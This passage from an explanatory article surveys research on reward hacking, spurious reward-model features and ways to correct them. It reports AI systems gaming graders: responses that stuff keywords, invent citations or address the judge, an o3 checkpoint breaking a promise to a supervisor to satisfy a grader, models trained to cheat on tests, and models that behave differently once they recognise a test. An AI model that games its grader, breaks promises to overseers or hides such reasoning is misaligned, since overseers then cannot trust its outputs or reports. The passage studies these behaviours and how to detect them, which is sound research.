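In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) checked how often such changes happen. They had GPT-4o edit texts to remove a surface pattern while keeping the correct label, such as whether a comment is toxic. A program checked that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B, a model from another family, checked the label. If an edit was rejected, GPT-4o got feedback and tried again. A human reviewer examined 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. Five of the six failures were borderline cases, such as an edit that softened "never" to "rarely".

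Even a rate like that can distort a small effect. Suppose 6 per cent of the rewrites that add praise to accurate reviews also make them false. On the invented scale, a model that follows quality scores those reviews 6 points lower. Among the accurate reviews, it would appear to penalise positive words by 0.06 × 6 = 0.36 points. This would cancel out a real preference for positive words of the same size. More pairs wouldn't help, because the error always goes in the same direction.

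### Looking for proxies that nobody has named

The two-by-two test works only for a feature that someone already suspects. Ravuru and Srivastava's software, also named UNMASK, searches for candidate features. It gives GPT-4o batches of training examples without their labels, and GPT-4o proposes surface patterns. Each pattern comes with a line of code that returns true or false for any text. For example, the code might return true if a review contains "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful". The software keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

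A pattern can predict the label without influencing the model. The software therefore edits the pattern out of a sample of texts, using the procedure described above, and measures how the model's predictions change. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as causally used if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

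They tested BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical stage, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. For example, removing negation words from the second sentence lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points.

The pattern most strongly linked to a label was a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second. Neither model showed a statistically significant fall for this pattern, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as evidence that a strong correlation in the data needn't affect the model. But they tested only 27 edited texts, and the average fall was about 7 points. They calculate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it may have missed a real one.

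Ravuru and Srivastava also tested BERT on film reviews, where many of the patterns were lists of positive words that predicted favourable reviews well. None of the eight patterns they could check on IMDb reviews, or the five they could check on a set of short review sentences, met the criteria for causal use. Removing the IMDb patterns changed BERT's probabilities by only 0.67 points on average. They expected this because reviews use words like "superb" to express the sentiment that the label records.

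This is weaker evidence against word counting than it seems. An edited review had to remain favourable, so it probably kept many other positive words. IMDb reviews average 231 tokens, and removing one or two positive words would hardly change the output of a model that counted them all. The result suggests that BERT didn't depend on those short lists, but it may still have counted words from a much larger vocabulary. The experiment also used a single training run.

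### What UNMASK found in a reward-model benchmark

Ravuru and Srivastava then applied the search to RewardBench 2, a collection of prompts with chosen and rejected responses that developers use to evaluate reward models. The table shows some of the patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the stated outcome for responses with the pattern, divided by the odds for responses without it.

| Part of the benchmark | Pattern | Outcome it predicts | Odds ratio |
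|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Safety | A refusal phrase after a request involving personal information | Chosen | 161 |
| Safety | "Sorry" or another apology | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Maths | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Factuality | "Renowned", "famous" or similar adjectives | Rejected | 1.6 |

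In the part that tests precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns survived.

Ravuru and Srivastava describe the findings as known reward-model biases, but they tested no reward model at this stage and ran no causal check, so the patterns are properties of the benchmark. Some may not be spurious, because the statistics can't separate a core feature from an accidental one. For example, refusing to reveal someone's personal information is probably what makes the chosen response better.

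The results are more useful as a warning about the benchmark. A reward model that rewarded apologies would do well on many of the Safety items even if it couldn't recognise a harmful request. A good score on those items is therefore ambiguous in the same way as a good score on reviews of decent kettles.

The search is also limited to shortcuts that a line of code can detect, such as the number of adjectives or headings. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it can't find shortcuts based on topic, style or meaning.

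### Reading odd responses from a model's activations

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, examine the model's internals instead. Their method mainly measures a model's uncertainty, but they also tried it on reward hacking, using 100 pairs of responses from an existing dataset. In each pair, one response did the task and the other gamed the stated scoring method, for instance by stuffing keywords, padding a list or inventing citations. One gamed explanation of photosynthesis ended with a note to the judge that it deserved a high clarity score.

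Three open models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral, processed each response as though they had written it. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of each response and averaged the difference between gamed and genuine responses over 70 pairs. To translate that difference into words, they used a "lens" that links directions in the activations to words the model is likely to produce. The closest words included "ironically" and "bizarre" for Gemma 4, and "joke" and "fake" for Magistral.

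The researchers built a direction u for each model from its 15 closest words, minus the average direction of 1,000 common English words. With h for the activations at the end of a response, the score is

score = u · h / ‖h‖,

which is higher the more closely the activations point along u.

The researchers measured success with AUROC, the percentage of the time that a random gamed response scores higher than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 50. On the 30 pairs not used to build the direction, the three models scored between 90 and 93. When the researchers rebuilt the direction without any examples of one cheating method, scores on the unseen methods were between 91 and 97. Length alone scored about 60.

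Adjective stuffing, strings of jargon and sentences addressed to the judge were among the easiest cheats to detect. Excess politeness and plausible invented citations were among the hardest. The false kettle review is fluent and believable, so it is probably hard to detect too.

The score detects text that looks absurd or insincere. Braun and colleagues recognise that it doesn't detect an intention to cheat, since the models didn't choose the responses. They report no comparison with a plain word count for this task, although counting adjectives might catch stuffing just as well. They did make that comparison for uncertainty. On Gemma 4, with responses of similar length, counting uncertainty words reached an AUROC of 52, while reading the activations reached 66.

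A developer could use such a score to pick out strange responses for a person to read, but the score doesn't show what a policy has learned to pursue. Probing the VADER-trained models for the word values used as the reward was a more direct test of that, but the results were inconclusive.

### A model that predicts its grader

A model can also pass the two-by-two test by writing whatever it predicts its grader will reward. A grader is any process that scores or monitors the outputs, such as a reward model in training. Adding examples with leaking kettles to the training data wouldn't expose such a model either, as long as it predicts the grader correctly.

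Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). An assistant that adds warm adjectives from habit may earn high rewards, but it isn't a reward-seeker, because its beliefs about the grader don't affect the habit.

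In one selected example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

Models don't always write such reasoning down. In the researchers' targeted tests, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned openly about a grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at one in 39 to 42 per cent, so someone who read only the reasoning would miss some cases. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader rewards isn't reliable either, because capable models may recognise the statement as a test and choose the answer they think the testers want.

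The researchers therefore change the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that present an invented claim as fact.

A single claim isn't enough. Suppose the documents claim that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact alternative to loops in the programming language Python, and the model starts writing more of them. It might be trying to satisfy the grader. It might also have inferred that users like list comprehensions, or the documents might simply have made that style more prominent. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, explain how a contrast reduces these ambiguities. They train two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader prefers a feature f and another authority prefers its opposite, and the other copy learns the reverse. Then

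grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the other authority prefers f.

In a version of this test for the review assistant, one copy would learn that graders reward warm wording while buyers want plain wording, and the other would learn the reverse. The table shows invented rates of warm reviews.

| Invented assistant | Graders reward warmth, buyers want plainness | Graders reward plainness, buyers want warmth | Grader gap |
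|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to satisfy the grader | 80% | 20% | +60 points |
| Tries to satisfy buyers | 20% | 80% | −60 points |
| Praises from habit | 80% | 80% | 0 |

A gap near zero can also mean that the assistant gives both authorities equal weight, or that it never absorbed the documents.

### Results with o3 and with models trained to cheat

Højmark and colleagues tested several checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. They began with three coding-style choices so that the model would have little reason of its own to prefer either option. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as training continued, though the amount of growth varied between evaluations. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so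 the growth doesn't look like a general tendency to obey whichever authority the documents mention.

They then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion and leadership wanted honesty | Broke it when the preferences were reversed | Grader gap |
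|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87 per cent was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it learned from any documents, so the documents behind that figure didn't make it much more willing to break promises. The large change came when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The gap is therefore evidence of the grader's influence, but the separate rates don't show how honest a model would normally be.

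To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different known target (users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership). On short Python tasks, one of four coding evaluations, each copy sided with its target. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. After that training, the grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b but far less for Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had judged to have learned the cheating less deeply.

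These checks support the measure, but the o3 trend could still have another explanation. A later checkpoint might represent graders more clearly, and so learn more from documents about graders than from documents about leadership. The gap would then grow partly because the belief about graders was stronger than the belief about leadership. The copy that followed leadership shows that such documents can work for both authorities, but it came from a different model.

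The gap also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model might value approval for its own sake or seek it to avoid being modified, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, so a large gap in coding needn't carry over to reviews. The o3 figures come from checkpoints without safety training and don't describe the model OpenAI released.

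None of the experiments varied the warmth of prose. If wording had an effect in the two-by-two test and the grader gap was near zero, that would suggest the review assistant's warmth was a habit, provided other checks showed that it had learned the content of the documents. If the gap was large, its warmth would depend on what it had learned about its grader, and could disappear in testing and return in use.

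## Ways to break the link between wording and reward

If tests show that positive words raise a review's score, developers can change the training pairs, the reward model or the training objective. They can add pairs in which the warmer review loses, but the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected in this way learned to penalise a feature rather than ignore it. Tie training, a method from Moya and colleagues, is meant to keep wording from affecting the score.

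### Ties with random labels

Two reviews of the leaking kettle might report the same faults, but one calls the lid "excellent" and "sturdy" while the other calls it "round" and "grey". If readers would find them equally useful, they count as a tie. The developer picks the winner by coin toss and adds the pair to the ordinary DPO data, without changing the loss function. The choice is random because always picking the plain review would teach the model to avoid praise.

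The effect of a tie is easiest to see from its loss averaged over both results of the toss:

loss = −½ × [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)], with m = β × θ̃s × d.

Here d is the number of extra positive words in the warm review, and θ̃s is the weight on positive words, measured as a change from the starting model. The margin m is the warm review's lead in implied reward. Both reviews contain the same facts, so the weight on facts doesn't appear in m, and the gradient for that weight is zero. The gradient for the weight on words is

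(β/2) × tanh(m/2) × d.

The function tanh is zero at zero, has the same sign as its input and levels off at 1. Training moves the weight against the gradient, which shrinks the margin. Once the margin reaches zero, the tie has no further effect.

Suppose β = 1 and the warm review has four extra positive words, each adding 0.5 points, so the margin is 2. The model then gives the warm review an 88 per cent chance of winning, while the coin toss gives it 50 per cent. The gradient pushes the weight up by 0.12 × 4 = 0.48 if the warm review wins the toss, and down by 0.88 × 4 = 3.52 if it loses. The average is a downward push of 1.52, which matches the formula. With a step size of 0.1, the weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.35 and the margin from 2 to 1.39. The next step reduces the margin to 0.91.

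Meanwhile, the ordinary pairs may push the weight back up, so training ends in a compromise. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the data, V their average squared difference in positive words, and T the same average for the ties. In the approximation near the starting model, Moya and colleagues show that ties cut the weight on words to at most

αV / (αV + (1 − α)T)

of its previous size. With 30 per cent ties and T five times as large as V, this is 0.32. Ties that differ strongly in wording therefore do more than ties that differ slightly.

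The reduction can be larger than this limit. In an earlier example, the ordinary pairs gave facts a weight of 0.81 and words a weight of 0.31. Adding the same mixture of ties changes these to 0.96 and 0.07. Ties don't act directly on the weight for facts, but it still moves towards 1.00, its value if the model had no access to the words.

In a linear model, the reductions closely followed the formula. In the neural network that Moya and colleagues tested, making ties a quarter of the data raised accuracy under reversed correlations from about 25 to about 70 per cent, and accuracy on ordinary pairs held up. The hotel model also improved. When the training set was small, ties made little visible difference in the neural network because sampling error was the larger problem.

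The two responses need not be exactly equal. In another linear test, the tied responses also differed slightly in their core features, and training still reduced the weight on spurious features. A more serious limit is that the margin measures only what training has changed. If the starting model already wrote the warm review three times as often as the plain one, a policy with a margin of zero still writes it three times as often.

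### Choosing which ties to use

A tie with no margin teaches a model nothing, so adding ties at random wastes some of the training. In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya and colleagues first train a model on the ordinary pairs alone and use it to score a pool of candidate ties. They then train a new model on the ordinary pairs plus the highest-scoring ties.

One of their scores, influence, estimates how much a tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. They measure reliance as the average squared contribution of those features to the margin. Influence depends on the strength of the tie's push, which is the tanh(m/2) above, and on whether that push still reduces reliance after including the opposing effect of the ordinary pairs. A tie can also increase reliance, for instance by lowering the weight on one spurious feature and raising it on another. In a linear model,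 influence correctly predicted the direction of the change for 99.8 per cent of ties. For a language model, computing influence requires a gradient for every tie and an approximation to the curvature of the loss.

The other score is the size of the margin, which requires only the probabilities of both responses under the policy and the starting model. Moya and colleagues prove that ranking ties by this score is best on average when only the margins are known. They assume that the spurious differences within ties are independent from one tie to the next and normally distributed, with variances and correlations proportional to those in the ordinary pairs. The expected benefit of a tie is then proportional to m × tanh(m/2), where m is the size of the margin, so a tie with a margin of 2 should help about 3.3 times as much as one with a margin of 1.

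Both results are exact only when the ties have very little weight in training. With more weight, similar ties overlap, because training on one also shrinks the margin of the other. Moya and colleagues therefore tested the rankings at full weight. The table compares accuracy on pairs with reversed correlations.

| Model or task | Ties chosen by margin | Random ties that did no better |
|---|---|---|
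| Linear model | 100 | About 300 |
| Neural network | 500 | 1,500 |
| Choosing hotels | 300 | 750 |
| Choosing safe answers | 500 | 750 |

The last two rows used the language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In the safe-answer task, the researchers inserted small blue diamond emojis, and in most training pairs the safe answer had more of them. They made ties by deleting every diamond from a safe answer. With 500 ties, selection by margin gave 92.1 per cent accuracy on hotels and 68.4 per cent on safe answers, while random selection gave 74.6 and 59.3 per cent. Influence did about as well as the margin on hotels and slightly worse on safe answers, so the margin, which takes less compute, seems good enough.

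A model could also score well under reversed correlations by learning to prefer answers with fewer diamonds. The researchers therefore also tested models on data where the spurious features had no relation to quality. With 100 selected ties, the linear model scored 80.2 per cent on such data, compared with 77.1 per cent with random ties and 71.0 per cent with none. However, when the training correlation still held, adding the full pool of 500 ties lowered accuracy from 86.0 to 84.2 per cent, because the spurious features had helped predict the winner.

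Selection saves training time, but someone still has to produce the pool. Selection may also favour faulty ties. If a rewrite makes a review false, a model that judges accuracy well will give the pair a large margin, and the pair will rank high enough to be selected. The random label then trains the model to ignore accuracy. At the 6 per cent failure rate that Ravuru and Srivastava found for rewrites, a pool of 1,000 ties would contain 60 faulty ones, and in the worst case all of them would rank in the first 100. The hotel and emoji ties avoided this problem because a program could change the spurious features exactly.

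### Ties for features that nobody has listed

A developer who suspects that positive words affect the reward can make ties by changing those words. If the developer is less sure which features matter, Moya and colleagues suggest rewriting responses along several plausible dimensions, such as verbosity, style and formatting, while preserving the content. A search like UNMASK could identify some of these dimensions.

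When there are no candidates, they suggest combining material from different prompts. For example, the developer could show the kettle prompt with two reviews of other products. Neither answers the request, so the developer can pick the winner with a coin flip. The two reviews will differ in many ways, including ways that nobody has noticed.

These pairs are less like the choices the model will face in use. A model could learn to ignore warmth in irrelevant reviews and still reward it in relevant ones. The reviews may not be equally bad either, since someone buying a kettle would probably find a review of a teapot more useful than a review of a lamp.

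Another possibility is to have several writers express the same test notes in their own words. If the margin between two versions is large, either the score depends on something in the wording or one version changed the facts. A person would need to read only the pairs with the largest margins to find out which. This method might have exposed a preference for goblins before anyone thought to count them. Moya and colleagues still consider constructing ties automatically an open problem.

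### Changing what the reward model uses

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Their main target is a preference for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown and one without. They ran both versions through the reward model and used sparse autoencoders to compare the features in its activations.

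For each feature, SteerRM calculates how much Markdown raises it on average and how much that rise varies between pairs. It then selects the ten features that best combine a large rise with low variation. Whenever the reward model scores a new response, SteerRM sets these features to zero, rebuilds the activations and lets the model finish its calculation.

The researchers tested six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B on RM-Bench, which measures how well reward models detect small differences in content despite differences in style. The method raised accuracy on the hard section by an average of 7.3 percentage points, while overall performance stayed about the same. Tests on a Gemma-based reward model and on another stylistic bias suggest that the method isn't limited to Llama models or to Markdown.

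Most of the strongest formatting features were in layers 1 to 3, near the input. This fits with Markdown being made up of visible symbols. The researchers searched only layers 0 to 9 because their autoencoders came from the base model and reconstructed the reward models' later layers poorly. Even in those layers, rebuilding the activations without removing any features changed the reward by about 0.65 to 1.14 points. A preference for vague answers probably depends on later layers, where this approach would be less accurate.

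Positive words pose a further difficulty because they can make factual claims. Deleting the markup from a heading leaves its meaning intact, but deleting "sturdy" would remove a claim about the lid. If the developer suppressed the features for positive words, the reward model's score might no longer depend on whether that claim was true. SteerRM is probably better suited to capitals and exclamation marks, which add emphasis without adding facts.

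In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) remove the unwanted information before training the reward model. They assume that hidden variables, some of them spurious, generate each text. A first model learns a representation that keeps only the non-spurious variables, and the reward model then learns from that representation. They report more robust reward models in experiments on synthetic and text data, but their main contribution is a pair of proofs about when the spurious variables can be separated from the rest.

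The first proof requires a surrogate, an observed variable that marks the spurious attribute. If the distribution of the spurious variables changes enough when the surrogate changes, the method can recover all the information in the variables that are independent of the surrogate.

The independence condition rules out a seemingly natural surrogate in the kettle example, the number of positive words, because that number correlates with quality in the training reviews. With that surrogate, the proof does not guarantee that the representation will keep information about quality. A better surrogate would influence wording but be unrelated to quality. For example, the developer could randomly instruct half the writers to sound warm and use whether a writer received that instruction as the surrogate.

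The second proof requires several raters instead of a surrogate. Suppose one rater considers accuracy and warmth, and another considers accuracy and length. Only accuracy influences both, so the method can identify it. The proof assumes that each rater's reward is a linear function of the hidden variables, that every rater uses all the genuine factors, and that no spurious factor influences every rater. If every rater liked warmth, the method could not distinguish it from quality. The developer also has to record who made each judgement, because a majority vote would hide the differences between raters.

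### When another bias takes its place

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) raise the main objection to correcting biases one at a time. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, they argue that after a developer removes one bias, optimisation can shift to other spurious features correlated with it.

In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an open reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens of response. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, and repeated each setting with four random seeds. The penalty shortened the responses, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with open-ended answers. Accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and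 accuracy stayed at the starting model's level.

The tilting formula shows how confidence can rise even if the reward for it stays the same. Suppose length and confidence are jointly normal in the starting model's responses, each with variance 1. The reward gives one point per unit of each, and β = 0.5. Optimisation then shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β.

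| Correlation between length and confidence | Rise in confidence with both rewarded | Rise in confidence after removing the reward for length |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 |

Removing the reward for length increases confidence only in the first row, where longer responses tend to be less confident, so the reward had been lowering confidence. In the third row, the same correction reduces both features. Lamparth and colleagues call any shift in another spurious feature redirection, so the term covers this welcome change as well as the harmful one.

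A negative correlation is plausible in their experiment, because short answers leave less room for phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". The penalty may also have overcorrected for a bias. If the reward model gave less than 4 points for 100 extra tokens, even the smaller penalty would have rewarded brevity. The loss of accuracy could then come partly from answers that were too short for the model to work out the facts.

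Refitting a reward model can also move a bias from one feature to another. Suppose the earlier prediction of quality from a noisy reading and positive wording also uses exclamation marks, which have a correlation of 0.6 with quality and 0.8 with positive wording. If the noise is independent of all three, the best prediction gives wording and exclamation marks a weight of 0.21 each. If the developer forces the weight on wording to zero and refits the model, the weight on exclamation marks rises to 0.37. Training on ties that vary only positive words would have a similar effect.

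Correcting both features together would prevent this substitution, but a third correlated feature could take their place. Lamparth and colleagues add that correcting many biases at once doesn't solve the problem if the developer checks the result only on a fixed set of responses. They prove that a successful correction, a substitution and an overcorrection can produce identical scores on such a set, even when the developer knows the true quality of every response in it. Those scores don't distinguish the three outcomes because a policy trained on the corrected reward will write responses outside the set.

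The 7.3-point gain from SteerRM and the hotel results are open to this objection, since they come from prepared texts. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to show that one bias had disappeared without another replacing it.

They recommend testing a corrected reward with at least two starting policies, either by training them or by selecting the best of several outputs. The developer should then measure correctness along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. They prove that these measurements can separate the three outcomes, provided the developer tracks the other spurious features. The proof doesn't cover unmeasured biases, so informed readers should also judge the review assistant's new reviews, since they may notice a habit the developer isn't tracking.

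### Training on the cases a policy handles worst

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing which situations a model is trained on, whereas the remedies so far change how it responds to wording. Its example is a mouse in another maze where the cheese is usually in one corner, so going to the corner earns nearly the same average reward as going to the cheese.

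Standard training maximises expected value, the average reward over a fixed mix of situations. Suppose the best possible reward for each kettle is 1 and 1 per cent of the kettles leak. An assistant that praises every kettle gets 1 for the sound ones and 0 for the leaking ones, so it averages 0.99. If training can stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best possible average, it can produce this assistant. In a shop where 90 per cent of the kettles leak, the same assistant averages 0.10.

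Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version of this result. If the share of situations that distinguish the proxy from the goal is no larger than the tolerated shortfall, some acceptable policy pursues the proxy. The proof shows that training could produce this policy, but not how likely this is.

Regret is the difference between the best reward a policy could earn in a situation and the reward it earns. Minimax expected regret trains a policy against an adversary that chooses the mix of situations with the highest average regret for that policy. Against the assistant that praises everything, the adversary would choose only leaking kettles, and the regret would be 1.

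This provably excludes goal misgeneralisation. The policy can see which situation it is in, so some policy acts optimally in all of them and has no regret. The lowest possible maximum regret is therefore zero. If training comes within 0.02 of that minimum, the policy's regret is at most 0.02 for every mix the adversary could choose, including the shop's, so the assistant must average at least 0.98 there.

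Using regret matters because some situations allow only a low reward. If a few test notes were so garbled that no review could score above 0.1, an adversary looking for the lowest reward would keep choosing them, and the policy might never learn about leaks. Regret is small for such notes because no other policy would do much better.

Grid-world experiments compared standard training on randomly generated levels with methods in which an adversary adjusts the levels to increase estimated regret. Standard training led to goal misgeneralisation. The regret-based methods were more robust, and the more advanced ones failed less often, but they didn't always find a policy with minimal regret. An adversary could find levels where the proxy and the goal differ, such as CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins, without knowing the proxy in advance.

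Part of this approach carries over to text, because a language model can generate test notes for faulty kettles as readily as a program generates mazes. Measuring regret is harder, because nobody knows the highest score a review of a given kettle could earn. The developer could estimate it from the best of many drafts, but the estimate would be too low if every draft shared the same fault.

The method also needs a reliable reward in the unusual situations the adversary finds. In a maze, a program can check whether the mouse reached the cheese. A reward model for reviews is probably least reliable on unusual products, and the adversary might choose them because the reward model's errors make the regret look large. An expert who knows the test notes would avoid this problem but could mark far fewer examples than a grid-world training run uses. The grid-world results therefore support the principle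 of searching for situations where praise and accuracy diverge, but they are weak evidence of how well an automatic search would work for prose.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

If the designer wrote the word count into the reward, the remedy is to change the reward, as OpenAI did when it removed the one that favoured creature words. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but leaves the wrong incentive in place. Minimax regret could make the problem worse, because too few positive words would count as a shortfall, and the assistant would be trained to praise even the kettles it had tended not to praise.

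If a reward model learned the count from sound comparisons, the developer can add ties labelled by coin toss, suppress the features that track the count, or learn a representation without them. Ties can also help when the raters themselves preferred warm wording, because the coin toss replaces their judgement on those pairs. Learning a representation from several raters can't help if they all share the preference. After any of these corrections, the developer still has to retrain the policy, because correcting the reward model doesn't change what the policy has already learned.

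If the rewards were correct and the policy misgeneralised, changing the reward model would address the wrong part of the system. The policy needs training on situations where praise and accuracy lead to different reviews, and minimax regret is one way to find them. With DPO, the developer can also add ties, which act directly on the policy.
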